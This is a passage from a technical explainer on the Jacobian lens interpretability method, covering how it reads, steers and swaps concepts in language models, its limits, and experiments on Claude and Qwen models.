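and applying the three rows of W_U, without normalisation, gives the new logits.

| Token | Row of W_U | Logit lens | Lens vector | Jacobian lens | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coming | (1, 0) | 2 | (0.2, 0) | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| fight | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 0.61 |
| night | (−1, 0.5) | −1.5 | (−0.2, 0.75) | 0.35 | 0.19 |

"Fight" now has the highest score. The score means that, averaged over ordinary text, strengthening this part of the vector would make the model more likely to write "fight" at this position or a later one. The result suggests that the second number affects what the model goes on to write more than the first does, which the logit lens could not show, but it doesn't establish whether "fight" is the planned end of the line.

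The lens vectors in the table are the rows of W_U J. Each one is a token's row of W_U multiplied by J, which maps it back to layer l, and its inner product with h gives the token's logit directly. For "night", the logit is 2 × (−0.2) + 1 × 0.75 = 0.35.

In real models, the final normalisation usually rescales the whole vector and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. *J-Comm* (2026), which uses lens vectors to let language models exchange internal states, therefore multiplies each token's row by these gains before applying the Jacobian. It then scales every lens vector to length 1.

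### Reading: lists, single scores and decompositions

The simplest way to read the lens is to rank the whole vocabulary and look at the top few tokens. This needs no prior idea of what the vector might contain, so it suits exploration.

A researcher interested in a particular word can compute the score for that token alone, using either the inner product of h with the token's lens vector or their cosine similarity, which ignores the vectors' lengths. Gurnee and colleagues test whether a concept is present by checking whether its score exceeds a threshold.

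Cosine similarity can rank the tokens at one position differently from the lens, which uses inner products. In the toy model, the inner products are 1.5 for "fight" and 0.4 for "coming", while the cosine similarities are 0.45 and 0.89. Most of h points along the "coming" direction, but that direction has little effect on later outputs. The length of the lens vector reflects this small effect, and cosine similarity ignores that length. Cosine similarity is still useful for comparing one token across many positions, where the lengths of the residual-stream vectors vary.

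A ranked list also tends to be repetitive. The lens vectors for "fight", "fights" and "fighting" are likely to overlap, so a vector that scores highly on one will score highly on the others. To get a list of distinct contents, Gurnee and colleagues look for a small set of lens vectors whose weighted sum is close to h, with no negative weights. They use an algorithm called gradient pursuit, which repeatedly picks the lens vector that best matches the part of h not yet accounted for, then readjusts the weights. Once "fight" is in the set, "fighting" is added only if it accounts for part of h that "fight" doesn't.

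Limiting the number of vectors is essential because a vocabulary has far more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so with enough lens vectors one can usually build any vector in many different ways. This happens even in the toy model, where the vector (2, 1) equals both 10 times the "coming" vector plus 0.67 times the "fight" vector and 11.3 times "coming" plus 1.33 times "night". Real decompositions use a small number of vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions, so exact ties are unlikely, but near-ties between related tokens can still make the choice of words somewhat arbitrary.

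Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of all sums of up to k lens vectors with nonnegative coefficients. With k = 1 in the toy model, it would be three rays from the origin, one per token. The J-space component of h is the nearest point in this set, here (2, 0) on the "coming" ray, and the remainder is (0, 1). A decomposition limited to one word would therefore give "coming", because it favours directions that account for much of the vector. The ranked list starts with "fight" instead, since ranking favours directions that strongly affect the output.

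In their experiments, k is usually no more than 25. They chose this limit by adding lens vectors and comparing the improvement in fit with the improvement from adding random directions. In the middle layers, extra lens vectors stopped being better than random directions at about 25 in the median case. k counts tokens, and several tokens may together stand for one concept.

These combinations account for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the residual stream beyond what random directions explain, so this kind of reading misses most of what the stream contains. The J-space component can still be important, because a small part of a vector can have a large effect on the output.

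All these methods also work on directions that researchers have found by other means. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses them to describe directions in the residual stream, both by sparse decomposition and by listing the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. The lowest-scoring tokens are informative for a direction because subtracting the direction promotes them.

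### Writing: steering, ablation and swaps

Researchers can also steer the model with a lens vector v by replacing its state h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. In the toy model, adding the "fight" vector with α = 1 changes h from (2, 1) to (2, 2.5) and raises the logit of "fight" from 1.5 to 3.75.

Ablation removes whatever part of h lies along v:

h − (v·h / v·v) v

A negative α also weakens the concept, but it subtracts a fixed amount, which may remove too little or push the vector past zero in the opposite direction.

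Steering and ablation both change how much content the vector holds. If the output then gets worse, the cause may be the missing concept or just an unusual vector. A swap is more controlled because it replaces one concept with a specific alternative. It also lets us predict a specific change in the output. If a model is using "spider" to work out a number of legs, replacing "spider" with "ant" should change its answer to 6.

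To swap a source token s with a target token u, one puts their lens vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix V. One then finds the amounts c of the two vectors that together come closest to h. This is the calculation c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. The new vector is

h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ exchanges the two entries of c. Everything in h that is at right angles to both lens vectors stays the same.

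In an invented example, the lens vectors for "fight" and "light" are (0, 1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0), both of length 1, and the stream is h = (0.4, 2.3, 5). The amounts of the two vectors in h are c = (2, 0.5), since 2 × (0, 1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) = (0.4, 2.3, 0). Exchanging them gives σ(c) = (0.5, 2), a difference of (−1.5, 1.5). The swap removes 1.5 units of "fight" and adds 1.5 units of "light", which changes h to (1.6, 1.7, 5). The third number stays at 5 because both lens vectors are zero in that position.

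The pseudoinverse is needed because the vectors overlap. The inner product of h with the "light" vector is 1.7, but 1.2 of that comes from the two units of "fight", which points partly in the same direction. Only 0.5 units of "light" are needed to account for h.

The lengths of the lens vectors matter too. With the unequal vectors in the table, (2, 1) contains 10 units of "coming" and 0.67 units of "fight". Swapping these amounts gives roughly (0.13, 15), which is nearly seven times as long as the original and might well make a model produce nonsense. If both lens vectors are first scaled to length 1, the same swap gives (1, 2).

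Gurnee and colleagues apply these edits at one or more layers and positions, often at every position across a band of layers. An edit at a single point may not last, because later layers can recompute the original concept from the rest of the stream or copy it from other positions. The researchers sometimes double the strength of a swap, which makes it more likely to change the answer but also moves the vector further from the states the model normally produces.

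### Built-in limits

The Jacobian describes the effect of very small changes to a vector, but the readout multiplies it by the whole vector. This would be accurate if the rest of the model were linear, but it isn't. For example, a unit in a feed-forward block may respond only once its input passes a threshold. Below the threshold a small change has no effect, so the average may give too little weight to a concept that matters only when it is strongly present. This problem should be worse for early layers, where the approximation covers more of the model. In about the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the readouts are mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers hold nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read them.

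The average J_l records what a direction tends to do in other text, and the later layers may ignore that direction on a given prompt. For this reason, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* treats the readouts as descriptive, not as evidence that the model uses the information, even though the lens comes from a causal calculation.

The Jacobian lens has one vector per vocabulary token, so it also can't name something that spans several tokens, such as "New York City". Abstract concepts may be spread over many loosely related tokens, or match none. This affects edits as well as readouts, because a swap can miss a concept whose direction in the model differs from every token's lens vector. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that this explains some of their failed swaps, and they have extended the lens to words and phrases of several tokens.

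The lens treats the contents of a vector as a collection of independent words, so even a complete list of concepts would not show how they relate to each other. "Dog", "man" and "bite" could all rank highly whether the model was representing a dog biting a man or a man biting a dog. The model may well encode which concept plays which role, even though the lens does not show it.

Some readouts make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues say that most middle-layer readouts are interpretable, but they haven't measured how many aren't. The unreadable ones could come from noise in the averaging, concepts without a single-token name, or real content that people fail to recognise. This makes it risky to rely on striking examples. Reading the top ten tokens at 25 layers for a 100-token prompt produces 25,000 entries, and a few are likely to look meaningful by chance.

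## How far ahead the Jacobian lens looks

The Jacobian lens averages a vector's effects on the current position and all later positions in a 128-token sequence, so its readout doesn't show how far ahead the words it ranks might appear. Suppose that strengthening one direction raises the logit of "fight" by 3 for the next token and has no effect after that, while strengthening another raises it by 0.1 at each of 30 positions. Each direction's effects add up to 3, so the lens gives both the same score for "fight".

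Most of the position pairs in the average concern tokens beyond the next one. The next token depends on the final vector at the readout position itself, and only 128 of the 8,256 pairs in a sequence (1.6 per cent) have the same source and target position. On average, the target is about 42 tokens after the source. But some pairs contribute far more than others, because a vector can affect some positions much more strongly than the rest.

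The details of the averaging also matter. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, note that the reference code, which sums the effects on later positions, skips the first 16 positions of each sequence. These positions are atypical because models direct an unusual amount of attention to them. Averaging over each source's later positions, instead of summing, would favour short distances, because sources near the end of a sequence have few later positions. In a full 128-token sequence, the present position's share would rise from 1.6 to 4.2 per cent. *REVEAL* (2026) warns that even a uniform mean over all pairs generally changes how much each source position counts, though not when all sequences are equally long.

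### Present-only and future-only lenses

Gurnee and colleagues tested how much the choice of target positions matters. One version of the lens counts only the effect on the present position and switches off attention between positions, which makes it similar in spirit to the logit lens. Another counts only effects on later positions, so it measures the vector's influence through attention. They compared lens recipes on Sonnet 4.5 by how well each recovered known intermediate concepts and how much ablating its lens vectors changed the output. The results were fairly consistent across recipes, and also when they held attention patterns fixed.

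The present-only and future-only lenses share no pairs of positions. If they perform similarly, the direction that promotes a word now must be much the same as the one that promotes it later. Attention can produce this similarity by copying content forward in the same form. Gurnee and colleagues found a small set of attention heads, the separate units within an attention block, that copy lens vectors to later positions largely unchanged. When they zeroed the 1 per cent of heads that did this best, 67 per cent of the 25 highest-ranked tokens stayed in the top 25 at the most affected layers, compared with 86 per cent when they zeroed random heads.

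These results are a reason to describe the readout as a list of words that the vector would tend to make the model say, on average across contexts, rather than as a forecast. Whether and when the model says those words depends on what follows. A lens that ignores every later position can still find unspoken concepts, so finding one doesn't require information about later text.

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model that its activations might contain an implanted thought and asked it to report what it detected. They then added the lens vector for "lightning" during the user's turn. The model didn't write "lightning" until the point in its answer where it had to identify the thought. So the question and the format of the answer, not the lens vector, determined how far ahead the word appeared.

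Comparing a readout with later text can also make it look more predictive than it is. In another experiment, the model read lists of 80 words, and the researchers counted a word as present if it reached the top 25 at any layer in the middle band. After the single word "shark", the readout already included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When all the words came from one category, nearly the whole list was present within the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. Scoring these words as predictions would yield correct ones dozens of tokens ahead, but the model was representing the category and had no information about which of its words came next. A fair test would compare the words that actually appear with others that fit the topic equally well.

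The readout also contains words from earlier in the text. In lists of unrelated words, the readout at any given comma contained about six of the earlier words.

### Accuracy at each distance

A more direct test is to measure how well the lens predicts the token at each horizon. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, does this for horizons 1 to 5. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at every horizon, by about 8 or 9 nats. One nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability. In GPT-2 medium, the gap was 5.0 nats at horizon 1, 6.8 at horizon 2 and about 7.2 at horizons 3 to 5. The gap should have narrowed at longer horizons if the Jacobian lens were especially good at finding later tokens.

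This is weak evidence about larger models. A self-described beginner wrote the post and fitted the lens on only 30 or 150 sequences, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The Jacobian lens also isn't trained to give accurate probabilities, so a measure based on probabilities puts it at a disadvantage.

Using ranks instead of probabilities creates a different problem, because a lens can score well by listing common tokens. A Jacobian lens reduced to the largest 1 per cent of its matrix entries beat the logit lens at predicting the next token in 7 of 11 layers. But across 60 prompts, only nine different tokens ranked first, and all were filler such as commas and spaces.

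### From noise to the next token

The lens's output also changes with depth. Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers of Sonnet 4.5 and numbered them from 0 to 100 by depth. In one example, they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", "orange" ranked first across a range of layers, but in the final layers the top token was "edly", which completes the word.

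Measured over many texts, the noisy readouts of the first third give way at about layer 38 to content that persists from one token to the next. After about layer 92, the readouts show the next token. Gurnee and colleagues call the middle band the workspace. They based these boundaries on several measures:

- Next-token accuracy is the share of positions where one of the lens's top tokens matches the model's own top prediction. It is near zero in most early layers, rises slowly through the middle band and jumps in the last few layers.
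- Excess kurtosis measures how far a few logits stand out from the rest. It is the average fourth power of the logits, after rescaling them to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, minus 3. A bell curve scores zero. If 9,990 logits follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ten more equal 10, the score is about 7.7. In Sonnet 4.5, it stays near zero for the first third of the layers, then rises, and falls again near the end.
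- Autocorrelation measures how often the token that ranks first at one position also ranks first a few positions later, compared with the same readouts in shuffled order. It is high in the middle band and low at both ends, where the top token changes from position to position.

All three measures depend on the lens, so they may partly reflect how it works. In early layers, the lens vectors lie mostly in a small part of the residual stream's space, so the lens has difficulty distinguishing tokens there, whatever the model represents. Some of the late shift also comes from how the lens is defined, because few attention blocks remain to carry a change to later positions. At the target layer none remain, so the readout concerns only the next token.

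Another experiment, which did not use the lens, supports the early boundary by showing that the model's processing changes at about layer 38. The researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, and replaced the country's input vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors. At each layer, they measured where the resulting vector lay on the line between the vectors for the two unmixed countries. In early layers, it moved roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed near one end until the mixture passed a threshold, then switched abruptly to the other.

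The late boundary has less support. Gurnee and colleagues call their choice "somewhat post-hoc" and offer no principled definition that separates the middle band's content from preparation for the next token. Next-token predictions sometimes appear in the middle band too, so a word found at layer 80 may be only a prediction of the next token.

Other researchers have applied these boundaries to different models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) averages its scores over layers 24 to 58 of 63, which correspond to 38 to 92 per cent of depth. Fixing the range in advance prevents researchers from choosing the layers that give the best result. But it assumes that the pattern occurs at the same relative depth in every model, and Gurnee and colleagues report that the transitions are more gradual in some models.

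### A prediction of the average future

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give a mathematical argument for treating the lens as a kind of prediction. They published the paper in August 2026 and describe it as work in progress. Let f(h) be the average of the final-layer vectors at the present and later positions, as a function of the middle-layer vector h. The linear prediction of f(h) with the smallest average squared error has the slope

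W* = Cov(f(h), h) Σ⁻¹

where Σ is the covariance matrix of h. This is ordinary linear regression with vectors in place of single numbers. The linear maps in *Future Lens* predict the final-layer vector at one chosen distance, whereas W* predicts the average over all distances.

The Jacobian lens uses the average of the local slopes, E[J_f(h)], where J_f(h) is the matrix of derivatives of f at h. When h has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and density p, this average equals W*. Integration by parts moves the derivative from f to the density:

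E[J_f(h)] = −E[f(h) (∇ log p(h))ᵀ]

For a Gaussian, ∇ log p(h) = −Σ⁻¹(h − μ), and substituting this gives

E[J_f(h)] = E[f(h)(h − μ)ᵀ] Σ⁻¹ = Cov(f(h), h) Σ⁻¹ = W*

The equality can fail when h isn't Gaussian. For example, if h is a single number and f(h) = h³, the derivative is 3h². When h is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative and the regression slope are both 3. When h is instead 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average derivative is still 3, but the regression line passes through (−1, −1) and (1, 1), so its slope is 1.

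Nonlinearity causes a separate error. Even in the Gaussian case, the best linear fit to h³, which has slope 3, leaves 40 per cent of the variance unexplained. Yan and colleagues measured both kinds of error in Qwen3-8B and found that they shrank as the source layer approached the final layer, which may help explain why early readouts are so noisy. Their formula for the total error adds the squares of the two, although one is an error in the predicted vector and the other an error in the matrix. A correct total would weight the matrix error by the spread of h.

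The argument also treats the later final-layer vectors as a function of h alone. In a real model, they also depend on the vectors at other positions, which usually correlate with h. A regression on h would pick up these correlations, whereas the Jacobian holds the other vectors fixed. Gurnee and colleagues use the same identity to motivate another method, and acknowledge that activations aren't Gaussian and that the output depends on more than one vector.

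The least-squares result therefore supports the claim that the lens predicts later output, but only in a limited sense. Under assumptions that hold only approximately, the lens's matrix is the slope of the best linear prediction of the average later output. The full prediction also needs a constant offset, which the lens leaves out, and even with the offset it would not show where any particular word will appear.

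### Nearby positions dominate

Yan and colleagues then measured how much each pair of positions contributes to the average. For source position t and target position t' they define the Jacobian energy as the squared size of the matrix that connects them:

E_l(t, t') = ‖∂h_final(t') / ∂h_l(t)‖²

In Qwen3-8B, total energy fell with depth. At each layer, a small share of the pairs of source and target positions accounted for most of the energy, which became more concentrated in later layers. Many of the strongest pairs, roughly the top 13 per cent in each layer, linked a position to itself or to one close by, especially in late layers. Others involved a few special positions that either affected many later positions or were affected by many earlier ones.

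The diagonal terms, where both positions are the same, are likely to be large because the residual stream carries a change directly to the final vector at that position, whereas other positions receive it only through attention. So although the mean distance between the paired positions is 42 tokens, much of the average's strength comes from short distances.

The special positions are harder to interpret. Yan and colleagues associate them with important concepts when they fall on meaningful tokens and remain stable across prompts, but a position that stands out regardless of the text may just be one of the early positions that attract unusual attention. In the GPT-2 post, leaving out the first 16 positions improved the correct next token's typical rank in early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out the first 32 improved it to 408. But Gurnee and colleagues found no meaningful benefit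 from excluding early positions on Sonnet 4.5.

If the weaker pairs mostly add noise, removing them should improve the lens. Yan and colleagues tested this by building lenses from selected pairs, using 200 sequences for each. They scored the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. The next-token score is the number of consecutive layers, counting back from the end, in which the top token matches the actual next token. The concept score is the number of layer-position combinations in which the intermediate concept appears in the top ten.

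| Pairs in the average | Next-token score | Concept score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.71 |
| Strongest 50% | 0.98 | 18.60 |
| Strongest 20% | 1.00 | 22.14 |
| Strongest 10% | 1.00 | 22.00 |
| Strongest 1% | 0.98 | 16.45 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.07 |
| All except same position | 0.63 | 15.02 |

Keeping the strongest 10 or 20 per cent of pairs raised the average concept score by about 18 per cent. Scores improved on five of the six sets but fell slightly on questions that require several steps of reasoning. The results have no error margins, so the smaller differences may be noise. A higher concept score means that the concept appears in more places, but it does not show that the model uses the concept.

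Petrowitsch and colleagues describe another way to weight positions, the J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey. This lens sorts a layer's vectors into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each cluster, and combines the averages using trained weights. The training rewards the lens for finding intermediate steps in labelled tasks, so its success on similar tasks is weaker evidence about the model than success with an untrained average.

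Yan and colleagues also tried to separate the two patterns. Removing the same-position pairs lowered next-token scores by a third, as they expected, but it also lowered concept scores by a fifth, which they had expected to stay intact. A lens using only the same-position pairs kept 91 per cent of the concept score, even though it includes no effects on later positions. This agrees with the results from Gurnee and colleagues' present-only lens. In both models, the lens can find most of these concepts through directions that would promote the word immediately.

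Multi-step questions were an exception. Removing the same-position pairs barely changed their concept score (16.75, compared with 16.58 for the full lens), while using only those pairs reduced it to 13.28. Effects on later positions may therefore matter more for these questions. However, the experiment doesn't fully separate near effects from distant ones, because the remaining pairs included some only one or two tokens apart.

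## Tests on unspoken intermediate concepts

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. It then edits intermediate concepts inside the model to test whether the answers depend on them.

### Comparing the three lenses

The six sets are multi-step factual questions, multilingual prompts, arithmetic, rhyming couplets, associations and typos. For each prompt, Gurnee and colleagues chose in advance a token position and at least one intermediate concept. Each concept is a single token that is not in the prompt and differs from the predicted output. For example, the model must identify Mars before it can answer one of the questions with "red".

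An intermediate counts as recovered at k if it appears among a lens's top k tokens at the chosen position, in any layer. Pass@k is the fraction of intermediates recovered. To avoid relying on a single value of k, the researchers plot pass@k against log k and measure the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the intermediate first scores 1. If k runs from 1 to K, an intermediate whose best rank is r contributes

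1 − log r / log K

to the average, or zero if r is larger than K. Take K = 100 and four intermediates with best ranks of 1, 3, 20 and 500. They contribute 1, 0.76, 0.35 and 0, so the score is 0.53. Moving an intermediate from rank 10 to rank 1 raises the score as much as moving it from 100 to 10.

The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on factual questions and associations, and substantial on the other four. On the Mars question, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it showed fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

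The tuned lens came last on every set and recovered almost nothing on associations and couplets. In those two sets, the readout position is a full stop or a newline, and the next token is the start of the next sentence or line. The distribution that the tuned lens is trained to match therefore contains almost no information about the concept. On one couplet, the tuned lens showed whitespace. On factual questions, the next token is the answer, so the tuned lens finds something related to the concept. On the Mars question, it showed "red" from layer 38 onwards, with "Mars" at lower ranks in some layers.

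When the three lenses instead had to predict the next token, the tuned lens came first and the Jacobian lens last. The two tests reward opposite behaviour. For example, ranking "Mars" first at a layer where the model is about to output "red" counts as a success on the recovery test but an error on the next-token test.

The recovery score may understate the Jacobian lens's practical advantage, because it counts an intermediate as recovered if it appears in just one layer. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, makes this point in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited from outside experts. Intermediates probably persist into late layers, where the logit lens works well, so the score doesn't reflect the earlier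 layers where only the Jacobian lens finds them.

Nanda also thinks most of the advantage comes from including effects on later tokens, because, by his reading, the present-only version is only slightly better than the logit lens. In his example, a model reading the name "Michael Jordan" retrieves "basketball" at "Jordan", before any question has made the sport relevant. "Basketball" is an unlikely next token at that point but a plausible later one. Gurnee and colleagues put less weight on this difference.

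A lens might recover a word through a direction that the model doesn't use. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues ablated each lens's vector for the intermediate and measured the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after. On the multi-step questions, ablating the Jacobian lens's vectors changed the output about twice as much as ablating the other two lenses' vectors. Swaps along the Jacobian lens's vectors also changed the answer more often, in all three Claude models they tested.

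### From eight legs to six

Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The Jacobian lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The model may have first derived "spider" and then used it to produce the number of legs, or it may have learned to go straight from "legs" and "webs" to "8", with "spider" as a by-product.

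Swapping the "spider" and "ant" lens vectors can distinguish between the two explanations, because the swap should leave most of the request for a number of legs intact. If "spider" is a by-product, the answer should still be "8". When Gurnee and colleagues made the swap at every token position, the top answer became "6".

General damage to the model would be unlikely to favour "6", so the result is good evidence that the model uses its representation of the animal to find the number.

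A similar test used a Chinese prompt asking for the opposite of "small". The middle layers showed the English words "big" and "bigger". Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the one for "long". The logit-lens evidence that multilingual models reason in English lacked this kind of intervention. But Nanda suspects that the vectors for an English word and its Chinese translation overlap heavily and differ mainly in a direction for the language. If so, swapping the English vectors also largely swaps the Chinese ones. The experiment shows that the model uses the concept, but not whether the concept is specifically English.

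In another test, the model read a record of choices between A and B that ended in A. The prompt then said that the latest outcome had made the model happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat or switch its choice. At the final full stop, the lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. The prompt names both strategies, but only the appropriate one was strongly present. Exchanging the strategies between the two versions reversed the model's choice in both directions.

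Arithmetic can also test whether intermediate results appear in the order the calculation needs them. Opus 4.5 correctly answers "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, and must compute 21 and then 42 on the way. In the readouts, 21 reached first place at about layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching showed that the same depths mattered for the calculation.

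Gurnee and colleagues measured how often swaps work on 50 two-step factual questions. They replaced each intermediate concept with a random one from the same category and counted the swap as a success if the model's top answer became the correct one for the replacement. Swaps succeeded in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With 50 trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a rate of 70 per cent runs from about 56 to 81 per cent, so Haiku's lower score could be partly due to chance.

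A failed swap doesn't show that the model ignored the concept. In a related experiment, the researchers swapped concepts that the prompt names, such as "France" in "the capital of France is". They used sixteen question templates about countries, months, animals and numbers, with twelve swaps for each template. The model gave the correct new answer for 76 of the 192 swaps at ordinary strength and 101 at double strength. At ordinary strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked, but none of the number swaps did.

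The swap's success depended on how closely the residual stream aligned with the original concept's lens vector beforehand. Number words had the weakest alignment, either because their lens vectors miss the directions the model uses or because the model processes small numbers without representations the lens can read.

### Whether the vector already contains the answer

Swapping "spider" for "ant" could produce "6" even if the model never looks up how many legs an ant has. The lens vector for "spider" might overlap with the one for "8", and the vector for "ant" with the one for "6". Swapping the animal vectors would then insert part of the new answer directly.

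An example shows how to test this. Suppose all four lens vectors have length 1, "spider" overlaps with "8" by 0.2, "ant" overlaps with "6" by 0.2, and the other pairs are at right angles. A stream with 3 units of "spider" then scores 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 on "8" and 0 on "6". Swapping the animals gives 3 units of "ant", which changes the scores to 0 on "8" and 0.6 on "6". Swapping "8" for "6" directly changes the scores by the same amounts. So if the overlap explained the result, the two swaps should start to work at the same depth.

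Gurnee and colleagues made both kinds of swap over different ranges of layers in Sonnet 4.5. In the successful trials, swapping the intermediate took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer. The model therefore seems to use the intermediate before computing the answer, as a two-step process requires.

Nanda raises a subtler version of the objection. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might activate a general direction for French things and, in parallel, a direction for capital cities. Adding the two could give "Paris" without first identifying France. If so, "France" and "Paris" would share the French direction, and swapping either should work about equally well. He considers this explanation unlikely for Sonnet, because swapping the intermediate worked much better than swapping the answer in the middle layers.

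### Concept directions found without the lens

All these swaps use lens vectors, so they can't show whether other parts of the model's representation would work just as well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a direction for each intermediate without using the lens. For China, for example, they averaged the residual stream over prompts that imply the country through different clues and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all intermediates. Varying the questions limits how much of any one answer the direction can contain.

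They split each direction into its J-space component (the best-fitting combination of 25 lens vectors) and the remainder. The J-space component typically explained only 10 to 15 per cent of the direction's variance. They then swapped each part separately on 90 two-step questions.

| What they swapped | Answers that changed to match the new intermediate |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
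| J-space component | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space component held fixed | 6% |

The J-space component had more than twice the effect of the remainder, despite being much smaller. The remainder's 28 per cent success rate may also come mostly through the J-space, because later layers can use a changed remainder to rebuild the concept along the lens vectors. When the researchers blocked this route by holding the original intermediate's lens coordinates at their values from the unedited run, the success rate fell to 6 per cent.

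Holding those coordinates fixed also keeps the original concept in place, which can counteract the edit to the remainder. The 6 per cent result means that the remainder rarely overrides an intact J-space component, but the model may still use the remainder.

The researchers also ablated the ten most active lens vectors at each position in a band of layers, sparing any whose token was among the ten the unedited model was most likely to write next. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to near zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage was almost unaffected.

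The model depended much less on these vectors to solve mathematics problems when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, probably because it no longer needed to hold the written steps internally. The lens can therefore be expected to find less about intermediate steps that are already available in the text.

### Missing words and unused words

The same researchers tested cases in which the model must have information that the readout doesn't show. Some text has line breaks at a fixed width, so a model continuing it must track the line's length in characters. Sonnet 4.5 broke the lines of one such passage at roughly the right column, but no number appeared among the lens's top three tokens anywhere in the prompt.

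The numbers appeared when the task required them. When asked for the length of a line in the same passage, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared in the readouts at twenty positions. When asked for the first letter of the count, it answered "F", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although it never wrote a number. Swapping the vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed the answers to "65" and "S". The same swap did not change where the model broke its lines. The pattern held across eleven passages.

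An empty readout is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks some information. The main support for this is that the model broke its lines correctly even though the readouts contained no count. The failed swap during line-breaking adds little, because there was hardly anything along the number vectors to exchange.

A test on grammatical tense gave a similar result, and this one directly measured the information the lens missed. Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for the past tense and removed its J-space component. A sentence in the past tense raised the probe's value by six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. Telling the model to imagine a present-tense sentence in the past instead moved "past" up the ranking and hardly changed the probe's value.

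A word can also appear in the readout without affecting the task. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish that didn't name its language, followed by one of several tasks. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often whatever the task. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the question's tokens.

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
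| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the country's currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language | Yes | Yes |

In the last task, the model still detected a French sentence in the passage after the swap. Across eight passages, the swap changed nearly every answer that required naming the language or reasoning from it, but had little effect on continuing the passage or detecting a change.

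But the researchers edited only the question, so the model could still attend to unedited Spanish words in the passage. The experiment shows only that continuing the text doesn't depend on the representation of "Spanish" at the question's tokens. The model may still use the same representation at the passage's tokens.

Whether a model uses a word can also depend on the layer. A further experiment used 63 items, such as a sentence about croissants and the Louvre that implied France without naming it. The model had to name either the implied country or a different one. Ablating "France" in the early part of the middle band barely affected the model's ability to name France, but made it fail about five times as often when it had to name a different country. The early representation therefore helps the model avoid the word but isn't needed to produce it.

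### Checks on open-weight models

The main results come from Anthropic's own models, so outside researchers can't rerun them directly. Anthropic gave Nanda an advance draft, and he, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They fitted the lens on 25 sequences and wrote new prompts for each of the six sets, using questions Qwen could answer.

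Each readout's score was the harmonic mean of the intermediate concept's ranks across the prompts, which gives the most weight to the best ranks. For example, ranks of 1 and 100 have a harmonic mean of about 2. Swaps were scored by how much the probability of the new correct answer changed.

| Prompt set | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Multilingual | Repeated, for both readouts and swaps |
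| Typos | Repeated |
| Associations | Low scores, which Nanda still counts as a success |
| Multi-step facts | Swaps had a weak effect, and swapping the answer always worked better |
| Arithmetic | Not repeated |
| Couplets | Not repeated |

Nanda defends the association result by saying that the test accepted only one correct word per prompt, and that related words ranked well above others in the examples he looked at. This is reasonable, but it relies on his own interpretation of the readouts. For the arithmetic and couplets, he suggests that the team may have made a mistake or Qwen may be less capable than Claude.

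The result on multi-step facts matters most for the argument about intermediate concepts. If Qwen was using the intermediate first, swapping the answer should not have worked better than swapping the intermediate. Nanda's explanation is that the facts Qwen could recall were too easy and involved pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. The depth comparison made this overlap unlikely in Sonnet, but the experiment on Qwen doesn't rule it out.

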